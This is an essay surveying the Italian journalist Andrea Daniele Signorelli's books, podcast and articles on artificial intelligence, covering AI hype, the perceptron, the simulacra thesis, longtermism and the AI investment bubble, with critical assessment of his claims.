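# Andrea Daniele Signorelli on artificial intelligence and society

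## His career and his first book on AI, 2017 to 2019

Andrea Daniele Signorelli (born 1982) is an Italian freelance journalist who writes about new technologies and their effects on politics and society. He has covered artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2017, when his first book came out, and much of his work criticizes hype, meaning claims that exaggerate what a technology does or earns.

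The International Journalism Festival's profile *Andrea Daniele Signorelli* lists some of his outlets: Domani, a national daily founded in 2020; the technology magazine Wired; La Repubblica, one of Italy's largest newspapers; and Il Tascabile, Treccani's online magazine of culture and science. A contributor's note in the architecture magazine Domus, *Andrea Daniele Signorelli*, adds the Turin daily La Stampa. He also writes for Guerre di Rete ("Network Wars"), a nonprofit news project on cybersecurity, surveillance and digital rights. Its monthly digest, *Il riepilogo del mese*, includes his article on the AI bubble, the idea that AI's future earnings will not justify what investors are paying.

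The journalist Carola Frediani started Guerre di Rete as a weekly newsletter in 2018 and added a website in March 2022. In 2024 she and Signorelli began an English newsletter, Digital Conflicts. In *Trump tech policy*, Frediani (2024) told her Italian readers that it would come out twice a month and for now would mainly be the Italian newsletter adapted for international readers, with more attention to Europe. Reletter's directory entry, *DIGITAL CONFLICTS*, records 24 issues, and three of the latest five concern the spyware company Paragon and the affair involving it in Italy.

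Signorelli also hosts Crash, a podcast for a general audience made with the company VOIS. MyPodcastData's *CRASH*, which copies the show's feed, lists 114 episodes up to January 2025. Several question trends of the time. In November 2022 he asked whether web3, a proposed rebuilding of the internet around cryptocurrencies, might be a swindle. A month later he asked what had happened to NFTs, digital certificates of ownership whose market had by then fallen almost 90%.

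The publisher Informant released his first book, *Rivoluzione artificiale* ("Artificial Revolution"), in June 2017, and Ledizioni, of Milan, reissued it in April 2019. He followed it with *Technosapiens* (2021), on how human beings turn into machines, and *Simulacri digitali* (2025), on the stories the technology industry tells about the future.

### Machines that connect data

*Rivoluzione artificiale* introduces AI to readers who know nothing about it. Its four chapters cover how AI works, the ethics of machines that might be conscious, the dangers of AI, and the future of work. Signorelli opens with the question the British mathematician Alan Turing asked in 1950, whether machines can think, and answers that they still cannot. People can, however, feed a machine so much data that it has to connect one item with another. Facebook suggests who is in a group photo by comparing the faces with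 years of earlier photos and with the profiles of the user's friends. Gmail catches spam and Amazon recommends books in much the same way.

(Turing's own answer was not no. He thought the question too vague to discuss and replaced it with a test, whether a judge could tell a machine's typed conversation from a person's. He expected machines to do fairly well at it by about 2000.)

Signorelli supports the argument with two examples. A program that learns to spot cats in photos does not know what a cat is. And the computer that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go did not have, in Signorelli's words, "the faintest idea" of what it was doing; it calculated which move had the best statistical chance of success. This description of the method is roughly right. AlphaGo, the program from Google's laboratory DeepMind that won in 2016, used one neural network to propose moves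 and another to estimate the chance of winning from a given position, and it searched ahead through the most likely lines of play. It was trained first on human games and then by playing against itself, so a good part of its data came from its own play.

It is less clear whether the conclusion follows. A few paragraphs later, Signorelli explains human learning as the strengthening of links between neurons when an attempt succeeds, then describes machine learning in nearly identical terms. If humans and machines both learn by adjusting connections, the mechanism alone cannot show that only humans think. He would need some further difference, such as a body or experience of actual cats. His cat example suggests one, but he does not develop it there. In the same opening pages, he also writes of software getting closer and closer to human-like reasoning, which fits poorly with his flat denial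 that machines think.

His account of the history is more reliable. Signorelli writes that researchers were split for decades over how to make a machine intelligent. Most worked from the top down and gave the computer every rule it needed. He calls this approach "creationist", though it is usually called symbolic AI. For translation from Italian into English, programmers would enter the grammar and vocabulary of both languages, and the machine would convert each sentence. This took an enormous amount of human labour and worked only where the rules were clear. It worked for chess, and IBM's Deep Blue used it to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it did not work for translation, which is full of exceptions and depends on context. Supporters of symbolic AI still found its success in chess and mathematics very promising, because these are things that clever people do.

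A small minority worked from the bottom up. They wanted the machine to find patterns in examples without handwritten rules, an approach called machine learning. Deep learning, the form behind most recent progress, passes data through many layers of simple artificial neurons, each picking out more abstract features than the last. Signorelli traces the idea to a 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that such neurons could carry out basic logical operations. He is too generous in crediting them with the learning as well, because their neurons had fixed connections. Historians usually credit the psychologist Donald Hebb, in 1949, with the idea of connections that strengthen with use.

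### The perceptron

The first case of hype that Signorelli examines in the book is the perceptron, invented by Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University. In July 1958 the New York Times described it as an electronic brain that taught itself. According to the article, within about a year it would perceive, recognise and identify its surroundings with no human training or control. Later it would think as people do, become conscious of itself, and perhaps travel to other planets as a mechanical explorer.

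Signorelli describes a machine made of a giant tangle of cables, motors and knobs, with 400 light detectors, built to imitate eight neurons. Each neuron combined some of the detectors' signals and put out a 1 or a 0. The results were terrible at first, but with supervised learning, in which a person supplies the right answers during training, the machine came to label triangles and squares correctly. But he adds that the prototype shown in 1958 weighed five tons, filled a room, and could only tell left from right.

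Signorelli confuses two machines here. The five-ton machine of July 1958 was an IBM 704, an ordinary commercial computer, and Rosenblatt's perceptron was a program running on it. Operators fed in punched cards, and after about fifty trials the program could separate cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The apparatus with the 400 detectors was the Mark I Perceptron, which Rosenblatt's laboratory showed to the public in 1960. The error makes the story slightly funnier than it was, since a five-ton device built specially to tell left from right is more absurd than a trial program on a rented-out general-purpose computer. It doesn't affect the main point, that the demonstration fell short of the promises.

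What the program did is simple enough to follow by hand. An artificial neuron multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. After a wrong answer, the rule changes each weight by

new w = old w + (right answer − given answer) × x.

A neuron takes input from two detectors, A on the left and B on the right. Both weights and the threshold start at zero, and the neuron should output 1 when the mark is on the left. The first left-marked card sets A to 1 and B to 0. The weighted sum is 0, which is not above the threshold, so the neuron outputs 0. Because that is wrong, A's weight goes up to 1. A right-marked card now gives a sum of 0 and the correct output 0, so nothing changes. The next left-marked card gives a sum of 1 and the correct output 1, so the neuron has learned to tell left from right without anyone writing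 a rule for it.

Signorelli says that today's networks, with their billions of connections, still work on the same basis as the perceptron, using data, supervised learning, and trial and error. This is a fair summary for beginners, but it leaves out the reason for much of the delay he wants to explain. A single layer of such neurons cannot learn some very easy things, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert described these limits in a 1969 book. Networks with several layers don't have these limits, but researchers had no widely used way to train them until the 1980s, when they adopted backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error. Computing power and data on the scale of the web came later.

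Signorelli suggests that Rosenblatt exaggerated the project's promise "perhaps" to secure money from the US Navy, which had taken an interest in it. The guess is reasonable but incomplete. The navy's research office was already backing the work by July 1958 and staged the demonstration itself, and the news-agency report of the day attributed the wildest expectations (a machine that would walk, talk and reproduce itself) to the navy. Both the navy and Rosenblatt were promoting the project, and the next sum at stake was about $100,000 to build a proper machine. Signorelli also thinks that Rosenblatt probably knew how absurd the expectations were. His evidence is the preface to Rosenblatt's 1962 book, where Rosenblatt complains that well-meaning popularisers insist on a capital P, as if the perceptron were one gadget and not a whole family of theoretical networks. When they ask how the Perceptron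 is doing, he is tempted to answer that it is very well, thank you, and how are the Neuron and the Electron? Rosenblatt wrote this joke four years after the press conference, so it is weak evidence of what he believed in 1958.

The case is awkward for a critic of hype because the promises did partly come true. Signorelli himself writes that this took almost sixty years, and he finds it incredible that people expect the same things of AI now as they did then. But the part that came true is substantial. The perceptron's descendants recognise faces and translate between languages, and the symbolic approach that most serious researchers preferred at the time does neither well. Rosenblatt was largely right about the direction, but he was badly wrong about the date, which is what an investor in 1958 would mostly have cared about.

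### Superintelligence

In this book Signorelli takes superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual task, seriously, even though he says that machines do not think and tells the story of the perceptron in a way that reflects badly on its inventor. He asks whether programs that can do a single job might develop into true intelligences, able to compete with people in every respect and perhaps one day surpass them. He writes that the great attention "very serious scientists" give to the matter shows that such worries no longer belong only to science fiction. In a noncommittal phrase, he calls the fear that super-intelligent robots might free themselves and supplant their masters "more or less justified".

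This argument rests on the fact that serious people study the danger. That is a reason to look into it, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is. The book's structure fits this modest conclusion. One part of the first chapter discusses whether AI will reach superintelligence, and the next covers the limits of AI. The chapter on dangers begins with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

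Signorelli also takes machine consciousness seriously. He asks whether people must find out if a machine that seems conscious really is, or whether its behaviour is enough to earn it decent treatment. He sees a problem with granting such machines rights, because people build them to do work and a machine with rights could refuse. The second chapter then discusses robots' claims to life, freedom from slavery, free speech and the vote.

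### Prediction and bias

The same chapter on dangers covers algorithmic bias, policing by algorithm, autonomous weapons and what he calls the collapse of reality. A system that learns by example from past decisions will also learn the prejudices in them. In a well-known case from 2016, a year before the book first came out, the American newsroom ProPublica investigated a program that scores how likely defendants are to offend again, and found it unreliable and discriminatory.

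Signorelli returned to prediction in the hundredth episode of Crash, on 13 November 2024. In his summary, which MyPodcastData copies from the podcast's feed, he leaves the old debate on free will open. But he claims with some confidence that as people hand more responsibility to predictive algorithms, they give up their ability to determine the future, and so in a sense their free will.

Three days later, his colleague Frediani described in a newsletter a study that complicates this. The study, published in the journal Social Problems, was based on interviews with about thirty American judges who receive risk scores before deciding whether to release a defendant. The judges used the scores selectively, often to justify a decision they already wanted to make. Frediani notes that thirty interviews are not many, but if the finding holds, Signorelli is partly wrong about where the loss of freedom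 occurs. Judges would still be free to choose and could use the score as an excuse, while defendants would face a score that may be biased.

### Work, and three forecasts

In the book, Signorelli makes much less cautious claims about jobs than about superintelligence. He argues that robots and software can already do a vast range of work, sometimes more precisely than people and at far lower cost, and that they have moved from unskilled work into the professions. His examples are programs that search case law for lawyers and IBM's Watson, which he credits with spotting early signs of skin cancer with extreme precision. Watson turned out to be a poor example for a critic of hype, since it did not become the doctor's assistant that IBM had advertised, and in 2022 the company sold off much of its health business. Signorelli writes that stopping or even slowing this revolution is a "vain hope"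 because the path seems irreversible, and that society should probably start to imagine itself without work at the centre of life.

In the last chapter, he discusses universal income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they have a job, as one route to such a post-work society. He also discusses a more extreme idea, Fully Automated Luxury Communism, in which the public would own the machines and everyone would live well from what they produce. The chapter also covers accelerationism, whose left-wing supporters want to speed up automation to get beyond capitalism.

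The opening pages also state three expectations specific enough to check. They appear in the 2019 edition, but some of the surrounding text seems to date from 2017, since it places 1958 "almost sixty years" back.

He wrote that the first commercial self-driving cars might begin to circulate in cities in 2022, which was very close. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, and in June 2022 its rival Cruise won permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. These fleets ran only in a few carefully mapped areas, and nobody could buy such a car, but Signorelli had predicted only a beginning. He worried about a car having to choose between hitting pedestrians and injuring its own passenger. Cruise's taxi business ended after a different kind of accident. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a woman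 whom another vehicle had just knocked into its path, did not detect that she was underneath, and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permit, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on the taxi business the following year. Waymo kept growing, and by spring 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week.

Signorelli noted that no digital assistant could yet organise a whole trip, but said this was "only a matter of time". He was proved right about eight years later. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on the user's behalf. Its advertised uses included travel booking, though it handed control back to the user for passwords and payment. Signorelli was less accurate about how bots would improve. He expected them to do so by collecting personal information from social profiles, apps and browsing habits, as far as privacy allowed.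 The advance came from large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Researchers at Google published the design behind them, the transformer, in June 2017, the same month his book came out.

Signorelli called mass unemployment a "spectre" but never forecast when it would arrive. Unemployment in Italy then fell from about 11% of the workforce in 2017 to about 6.5% in 2024. A national rate can hide losses among particular workers, and it doesn't show what much stronger AI will do. But the book describes robots as already replacing people at lower cost and with greater precision, and on that premise the rate should have risen by now.

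The argument has hardly changed since 2017. In September 2026, *Le macchine lavoreranno al nostro posto* (2026), in the Italian daily Il Riformista, urged readers to decide what society to build for when the system needs less and less of their work. That is almost exactly Signorelli's position of 2017, and the change it describes is still a prediction. Gilman (2026), in *Il valore del lavoro umano*, an essay translated by the weekly Internazionale that November, grants that AI may transform work more radically than the internet did, but expects something less catastrophic than the prophets of doom predict. Gilman notes that the loom, the car and the spreadsheet each raised fears about the end of human usefulness, and each time work moved elsewhere. This history counts against Signorelli's position only as far as AI resembles those earlier machines. The loom replaced one skill and left people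 many others to move to, whereas his argument depends on AI taking over those others too, including intellectual skills.

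## Two books on people, machines and the stories told about technology, 2021 to 2025

Signorelli's second book, *Technosapiens* (2021), argues that human beings are becoming more like machines, reversing the common worry that AI is becoming more human. According to its publisher, D Editore, digital technologies are merging with the body and creating the conditions for a humanity that is more efficient, more rational, faster and easier to measure. The publisher's examples are the smartphone, the augmented-reality headset (which lays digital images over what the wearer sees) and the brain-computer interface, which lets a person control a device with signals from the brain. The publisher calls the brain-computer interface a utopia, and asks who really gains from all this and what people lose in return.

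Signorelli seems to think of turning into a machine mostly as picking up habits from a device, rather than having an implant or taking orders from software at work. In September 2026 he told Federica Basili of the news site Giornalettismo that people have always moved towards a closer integration of body and technology, despite a great many problems. His example is reading reviews on Google Maps in the underground on the way to the shop. He still has to take his phone out of his pocket to do this, but he expects smart glasses to remove that step before long.

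Implants have progressed much less. Elon Musk's company Neuralink first implanted a device in a person in January 2024, and by September 2025 twelve people had one. They had severe paralysis and used the implant to control a computer by thought. This restored something most people do by hand, so it is poor evidence that humanity as a whole is becoming faster or more rational.

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people and is therefore part of his mind. If they are right, people have been merging with their tools at least since they learned to write, and the smartphone continues that habit. But nobody earns anything when Otto opens his notebook, whereas Google decides which reviews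 its users see first, sells advertising around them and can record where the users go. The question of who gains is therefore more interesting than the claim about becoming machines, and Signorelli's next book takes that question further.

### Simulacra

*Simulacri digitali* (2025) argues, according to its publisher ADD Editore, that the story told about technology now "perhaps" shapes the present and steers the future more than technology itself does. Marketing, storytelling and finance rig that story by creating an illusion of what is coming, which then helps to change the real world for political, economic and speculative ends. In the publisher's account, Silicon Valley is in this way building a simulation of reality that is no longer a separate virtual world but a new way of filling and managing people's lives.

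A simulacrum is a copy that has taken the place of the thing it copied, or that never had an original. Signorelli told Basili that he took the idea from the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard and adapted it to the digital world. Baudrillard's best-known image, from 1981, comes from a Jorge Luis Borges story about an empire whose mapmakers draw a map as large as the empire. In the story the map falls to pieces and the land remains, but Baudrillard thought that in modern societies the land was falling to pieces under the map.

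Signorelli's first example is people who buy technical gear to go jogging in the morning, simulating what they once did for real, when running was their fastest way of getting around. The second is "zero-kilometre" food, the Italian term for local produce, which labels what was until very recently the normal way to eat. These examples don't show that anything is wrong, because jogging improves fitness even when the jogger has nowhere to go, and the label doesn't change how local food tastes.

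He also rejects the obvious reading of his theory, that the online world is false and the offline world true, and calls that division mistaken and out of date. He objects to big technology companies pushing their way into people's lives violently and distractingly, and altering experiences to suit their own interests instead of enriching them. This argument is about power and doesn't depend on Baudrillard, because a company can turn a friendship or a shopping trip to its own advantage without making it any less real. His concern goes back to the start of his career. He began writing about technology in about 2014, after working in an online newsroom where everyone talked about search rankings and social media, and where he saw how strongly algorithms affected the quality and distribution of news.

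The book's subjects include AI, the death of the web, illusions of immortality and relationships with robots. The thesis suits immortality best, because there the story is far ahead of the technology. Altos Labs, a company that studies how to rejuvenate cells, started in 2022 with $3 billion, yet nobody has lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 at the age of 122.

AI draws visitors away from websites largely because the product works, not because of the stories told about it. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on a search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it did not. Relationships with chatbots also have real effects on people. When the company behind Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, removed erotic conversation in February 2023, many users grieved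 as though a partner had changed overnight.

### The metaverse

Signorelli's favourite example is the metaverse, the three-dimensional virtual world in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, expected people to meet, work and play. He calls it the most explicit attempt to build a simulacrum of reality that would swallow reality. He would have understood a virtual world for games or specialised training, but this one was for seeing friends, going to bars and doing sport, which people can do well in the physical world.

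In his account the need was Zuckerberg's. The metaverse promised an endless supply of data to make money from. It would also have given Zuckerberg what he had always lacked, ownership of the devices and the operating system that his services run on. (Facebook and Instagram reach most people through phones whose software comes from Apple or Google.)

The metaverse both supports and undermines the thesis of *Simulacri digitali* that stories shape the present more than technology does. The story of the metaverse attracted a lot of money. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021, and the consultancy McKinsey estimated the following June that the metaverse might generate up to $5 trillion a year by 2030. Meta's division for headsets and virtual worlds lost about $13.7 billion in 2022 and $16.1 billion in 2023. But Horizon Worlds, Meta's main virtual world, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users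 in October 2022, against an original target of 500,000 by the end of that year, according to documents the Wall Street Journal obtained. The story seems to have persuaded executives and investors but had little effect on the intended users. If the thesis were right, one of the best-funded stories in the industry's history should have attracted more of them.

Signorelli's explanation connects the two books. Digital life has been merging with physical life for decades, as *Technosapiens* described, but the metaverse was instead meant to move people's whole experience into a digital world. He calls this "almost a violence" against what people wanted.

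A more mundane explanation is that headsets were heavy and expensive and there was not much to do in them. The sales of Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, two million pairs between October 2023 and early 2025, fit both explanations. The glasses add to the physical world instead of replacing it, but they are also light and fairly cheap, and they look like ordinary glasses. Roblox, a platform of three-dimensional worlds built by its users, is harder for Signorelli to explain. It had about 85 million daily users at the end of 2024, many of them children who go there largely to be with their friends. He makes an exception for games, but much of what happens on Roblox is ordinary socialising, and it happens on phones and laptops that the players already had.

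### Whether newspapers repeat the companies' story

A company's story can shape the present only if somebody spreads it. In *La rappresentazione mediatica dell'IA in Italia*, Carrer and Chiusi (2026) examined how four Italian dailies wrote about AI. The Hermes Center, an Italian digital-rights organisation, published their research in July 2026 with support from Open Society Foundations. Laura Carrer, like Signorelli, writes for Domani and Guerre di Rete, and Fabio Chiusi has written a critical book on Elon Musk, so they come to the subject with sympathies close to Signorelli's.

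They read 563 articles from the print editions of Corriere della Sera, Il Sole 24 Ore, La Repubblica and Il Giornale, published between 1 May and 15 August 2024. They had planned to cover a full year, but the papers' archives made that impractical. Someone had to search paper copies of La Repubblica and Il Giornale in libraries in Milan and Udine. To keep the work manageable, they capped the two papers with the most coverage at 212 articles each. Corriere reached 200 articles in two months, while Il Giornale yielded only 97 in three and a half.

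For each article, they recorded where and how prominently it appeared, which companies and institutions it named and in what role, and its main frame. A frame is the angle from which an article presents its facts, such as productivity, surveillance or a threat to jobs. It affects how readers interpret the facts without changing them.

Much of what Carrer and Chiusi found supports Signorelli. All four newspapers covered AI mainly as a business story, from the point of view of executives rather than employees. They presented it as an unstoppable revolution to which society should adapt without much hesitation. They treated the benefits as real and illustrated them with particular products, usually relying on the makers' claims. The risks they described were mostly hypothetical, such as machines dominating people, except for copyright, which affects newspapers directly. Voices from Silicon Valley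 dominated the coverage, and Carrer and Chiusi found none from civil society or from people whom AI systems had harmed. The European Union gave final approval to the AI Act during the months they studied, but the newspapers hardly discussed its contents, even though they printed calls for "rules".

Corriere and Il Giornale printed contradictory views of AI, presenting it as a helper in some articles and as a replacement for human beings in others. La Repubblica was consistently more critical and treated AI as a political choice and a source of conflict and power. Il Giornale, the conservative paper of the four, warned several times that AI shares might be a bubble.

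So the Italian press did often repeat the industry's account of itself, at least in print and in the summer of 2024. The research did not cover whether readers believed it. The metaverse is a reason to doubt that they did, since the press gave it a lot of attention too.

### Stories that come true

A more basic problem for *Simulacri digitali* is that a story can serve a company and still be true. OpenAI gains if people believe that its models will soon do original science, and it would gain just as much if the models really did. Since the book appeared, AI has moved some way towards making that story true. An announcement in September 2026 credited a team at OpenAI with solving one of the Millennium problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Sanguinetti (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, described the announcement as not without controversy.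 The problem concerns the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and the team used a system of AI agents based on a language model that the company had not released to the public.

Signorelli might answer that this is still simulation. He told Basili that scientists have gradually put AI together since the 1940s, then corrected himself to say that they have at least got it to simulate. The difference sometimes matters a great deal, since a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. But a simulated calculation that gives the right answer is a calculation, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether its author understood it. The same goes for most of what companies want to sell, which is work that customers can inspect and use.

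Only the weaker part of the thesis holds up. Stories about the future do influence investment and policy before anyone can check them, and true stories do so as much as false ones. But calling a technology an "illusion" requires evidence in each case. The word fits the metaverse but mostly doesn't fit AI's abilities. It may yet fit AI's profits, which Signorelli's later articles concentrate on.

### Longtermism and the end of the world

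Signorelli has been harsher about what some people in Silicon Valley believe. In March 2023 he published an article in Il Tascabile whose title calls longtermism the Valley's new "fanatical utopia". Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. In *Il problema con Elon Musk e con il lungotermismo*, Paura (2023) quotes him calling it a "millenarian sect". It is not clear whether he would say the same of effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It is also unclear whether he expects artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks.

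A numerical example shows the reasoning he was attacking. Suppose that one disaster would kill 99% of the eight billion people alive, or about 7.9 billion, and that the survivors would recover. Another would kill everyone, and so would also prevent the births of, say, 800 billion people in later centuries. If those people count, the second disaster means the loss of 808 billion lives, roughly a hundred times as many as the first. A longtermist would therefore give priority to preventing the second, unless it were at least a hundred times less likely or much harder to prevent. If the assumed future population is larger, even a very unlikely extinction can outweigh almost any present suffering, which gives the charge of fanaticism some force.

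Paura shares much of the dislike of Musk but thinks that critics like Signorelli go too far. Critics often complain that longtermists rank climate change below asteroids because only an asteroid could kill everyone. Paura points out that the philosopher Toby Ord, in one of the movement's main books, puts the chance of an extinction-level impact this century at 1 in 150 million and the existential risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000, which is 150,000 times higher. Ord's figure for AI that does not share human values is 1 in 10. Concern for the long term is also much older than Musk's interest in it and more widely shared. In 2013 an Oxford commission whose members included the economist Amartya Sen called for institutions that take future generations into account, and Paura asks whether that was extremism too. He fears that critics will leave the future to the billionaires. He adds that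 people once dismissed warnings about pandemics as alarmism.

Signorelli explained the religious comparison to Basili in 2026. Millenarian movements expect an apocalypse at the end of time, and he sees "exactly the same" lens in how people talk about AI. He contrasts this with AI's actual history, in which scientists built a tool over decades in many laboratories. The comparison fairly describes how some people talk, but it is a weak argument about the danger. Physicists also built the atomic bomb step by step, and people who give an AI catastrophe a one-in-ten chance and try to prevent it are unlike most millenarian sects.

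His tone has changed a good deal since his first book, where he called the fear of superintelligence "more or less justified" because very serious scientists took it seriously. By that test, the fear has become more justified. In May 2023, two months after Signorelli's article on longtermism, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it, and a reader of *Simulacri digitali* might suspect them of advertising how powerful their products were. Hinton is harder to suspect, because he had left Google that month so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

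## His articles on the AI bubble, AI in war and regulation, 2024 to 2026

In October 2025 Signorelli turned from Silicon Valley's beliefs to its earnings in an article for Guerre di Rete, "La bolla dell'intelligenza artificiale sta per scoppiare" ("The AI bubble is about to burst"). The editors added a question mark when they reused the title for the month's digest, Guerre di Rete's *La bolla dell’intelligenza artificiale sta per scoppiare?* (2025), and the question suits his argument better than the statement.

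He wrote that the immense sums spent on large language models had "for the moment" brought no economic results worth noting, and that it was not at all clear what sustainable business model ChatGPT and its rivals could have. He added that some of the financing was opaque, and that there were plenty of signs that the hype, financial and otherwise, could end in a "colossal disappointment". The first claim is about 2025 and the last is only a possibility, so the only forecast for the near future is in the title, and editors often choose titles.

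### The accounts in 2025

His first claim was largely right at the time. A month earlier, L’Indipendente's *L’economia dell’IA per adesso è molto diversa da come viene solitamente raccontata* (2025) had cited an estimate by MIT researchers that 95% of companies' pilot projects with generative AI fell short. That estimate is weaker than it looks because it rests largely on interviews and surveys. The same researchers found that employees at most of the companies were using chatbots through personal accounts, which could save a lot of time without improving the results of any official project.

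According to The Signal's *Una maxi bolla pronta a esplodere in Borsa* (2026), yearly investment in data centres and AI chips came to about $250 billion, nearly seven times the $37 billion of revenue. The comparison is a little unfair, since a data centre earns money for several years. But if the equipment lasts five years, writing off one year's purchases still costs $50 billion a year, before electricity and staff. Revenue would have to grow fast to cover that.

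OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was the extreme case. Fortune Italia's *La bolla dell’AI sta per scoppiare* (2025) compared its spending commitments of about $1.5 trillion with its annual revenue of $13 billion. The commitments equal about 115 years of revenue at that rate. The article also reported that OpenAI lost $12 billion in one quarter. Reporters had calculated the loss from the accounts of Microsoft, a large shareholder, because OpenAI did not publish its own.

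### Money that comes back

The financing has become stranger since Signorelli wrote. According to Giacché and Tonoletti (2026), in *IA*, OpenAI buys computing capacity from companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave, which buy their chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia invests in its customers or guarantees their debts. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of up to $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. Giacché and Tonoletti work in the research office of the Italian bank Banca del Fucino and were checking the bank's own earlier study, so they had some incentive to confirm it.

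Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a customer that spends all of it on Nvidia chips, and the chips cost $3 billion to make. Nvidia records $10 billion of sales, though the cash was its own. On balance, it has spent $3 billion and gained a stake in the customer. If the customer finds enough paying users, the stake is worth having and the sales reflected real demand. If the customer fails, Nvidia loses both the stake and the future orders. Similarly, OpenAI shareholders that counted its rising valuation as income would have to record a loss if the valuation fell.

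"Opaque" is only partly accurate here. The companies announced many of the deals themselves, but outsiders can't easily see how much demand would remain without those deals.

Debt adds to the risk. The five largest data centre operators issued $121 billion of bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and Giacché and Tonoletti cite a Goldman Sachs forecast of $250 billion for 2026 and $400 billion for 2027. A fall in share prices would also hurt many people who never chose to invest in AI. Banca del Fucino's *IA Bolla o non Bolla* (2025) attributes to AI more than 75% of the growth of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, between the end of 2022 and 2025. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Che cosa succede se scoppia la bolla dell’intelligenza artificiale* (September 2026) predicted that a crash would do more damage than the dot-com crash of 2000 and would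 also hurt Europe.

### Fourteen months later

By early December 2026 the bubble, if it was one, had not burst, but share prices had fallen sharply at times. Nvidia's shares dropped 15% between mid-May and the end of July, to $200. That was slightly below their price in late October 2025, when the company first reached a value of $5 trillion, so a reader who had sold Nvidia because of Signorelli's title would have missed no gain by the end of July. The main South Korean share index, which depends heavily on makers of memory chips, fell about 40% from its June peak. On 14 October CoreWeave, in which Nvidia owns 11%, fell by more than 20% in a day. Lubello (2026), in *I primi scricchiolii dell’intelligenza artificiale*, thought that such falls might be the first signs of a storm or might soon be forgotten. Lenders and investors were also asking AI companies for stricter terms, according to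 Sky TG24's *L'AI verso una nuova bolla?* (2026).

Then, on 19 November, Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest share offering on record, and the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they stood about 45% above it.

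This is evidence against "about to burst" but not against "bubble", because a bubble consists of high prices. To be worth $1.75 trillion at 25 times yearly profit, Anthropic would have to earn $70 billion a year, more than Meta earned in 2024. The share price only reflects buyers' expectations about whether it will. The base offering was also only about one share in eighteen, so a fairly small group of keen buyers set the price for the whole company.

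The evidence on business models is still mixed. Anthropic has persuaded investors that it has a business model. In December 2026, Fortune published *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. Taken literally, the title means that revenue is still growing, but OpenAI's spending plans assume a great deal of growth. Signorelli's second claim therefore looks too sweeping for the industry, though it may prove right about OpenAI, the company he named.

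### Whether the technology disappointed

Cisco, which made the equipment that carries internet traffic, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. It was profitable, and the internet grew as much as its admirers hoped. Its shares still lost more than 80% of their value, and people who bought at the peak had to wait until December 2025 for the price to recover, even though they were right about the technology. The Signal makes the same point about railways and electricity, whose bubbles left valuable things behind when they burst.

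So a crash in AI shares would not show that AI fails, and Signorelli's warning that the disappointment might be more than financial has to be tested separately. Progress in mathematics since then counts strongly against it. In July 2025, three months before his article, the best AI score on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, was about 5%. By September 2026 an OpenAI model had reached 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had assumed in many results about how hard problems are to solve. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, until then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November, also with AI.

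Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Many office tasks can't be checked this way, and a company can't infer from AI's success at proofs whether its own pilot project will be profitable. Still, nobody who expected the technology itself to be a colossal disappointment would have predicted these results.

The progress may even make the financial problem worse. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A company whose prices fell as fast would have to sell thirteen times as many answers each year just to keep its revenue level. It can avoid this by selling newer and better models at higher prices, but only while customers need them. Giacché and Tonoletti think that many don't. They report that Chinese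 models accounted for more than half of the text processed in recent months on OpenRouter, a platform popular with programmers, and that Western companies such as Airbnb and Siemens seem to prefer cheaper Chinese models for most of their tasks. Such competition turns a new technology into something every firm has, and the gains go mostly to its users. Signorelli presents weak profits and technical disappointment together, as if one supported the other. A crash is now more likely to happen because AI works well but becomes too cheap to repay the people who financed it.

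### AI in war

Palantir, an American data company that works for the armed forces, was one of the most expensive AI stocks of late 2025. Fortune Italia put Palantir's market value at $450 billion, about a hundred times its revenue. The company's Maven system is central to Signorelli's "Che cosa fa l'intelligenza artificiale in guerra" ("What AI does in war", April 2026). An extract appears in Guerre di Rete's *Geopolitica tecnologica* (2026).

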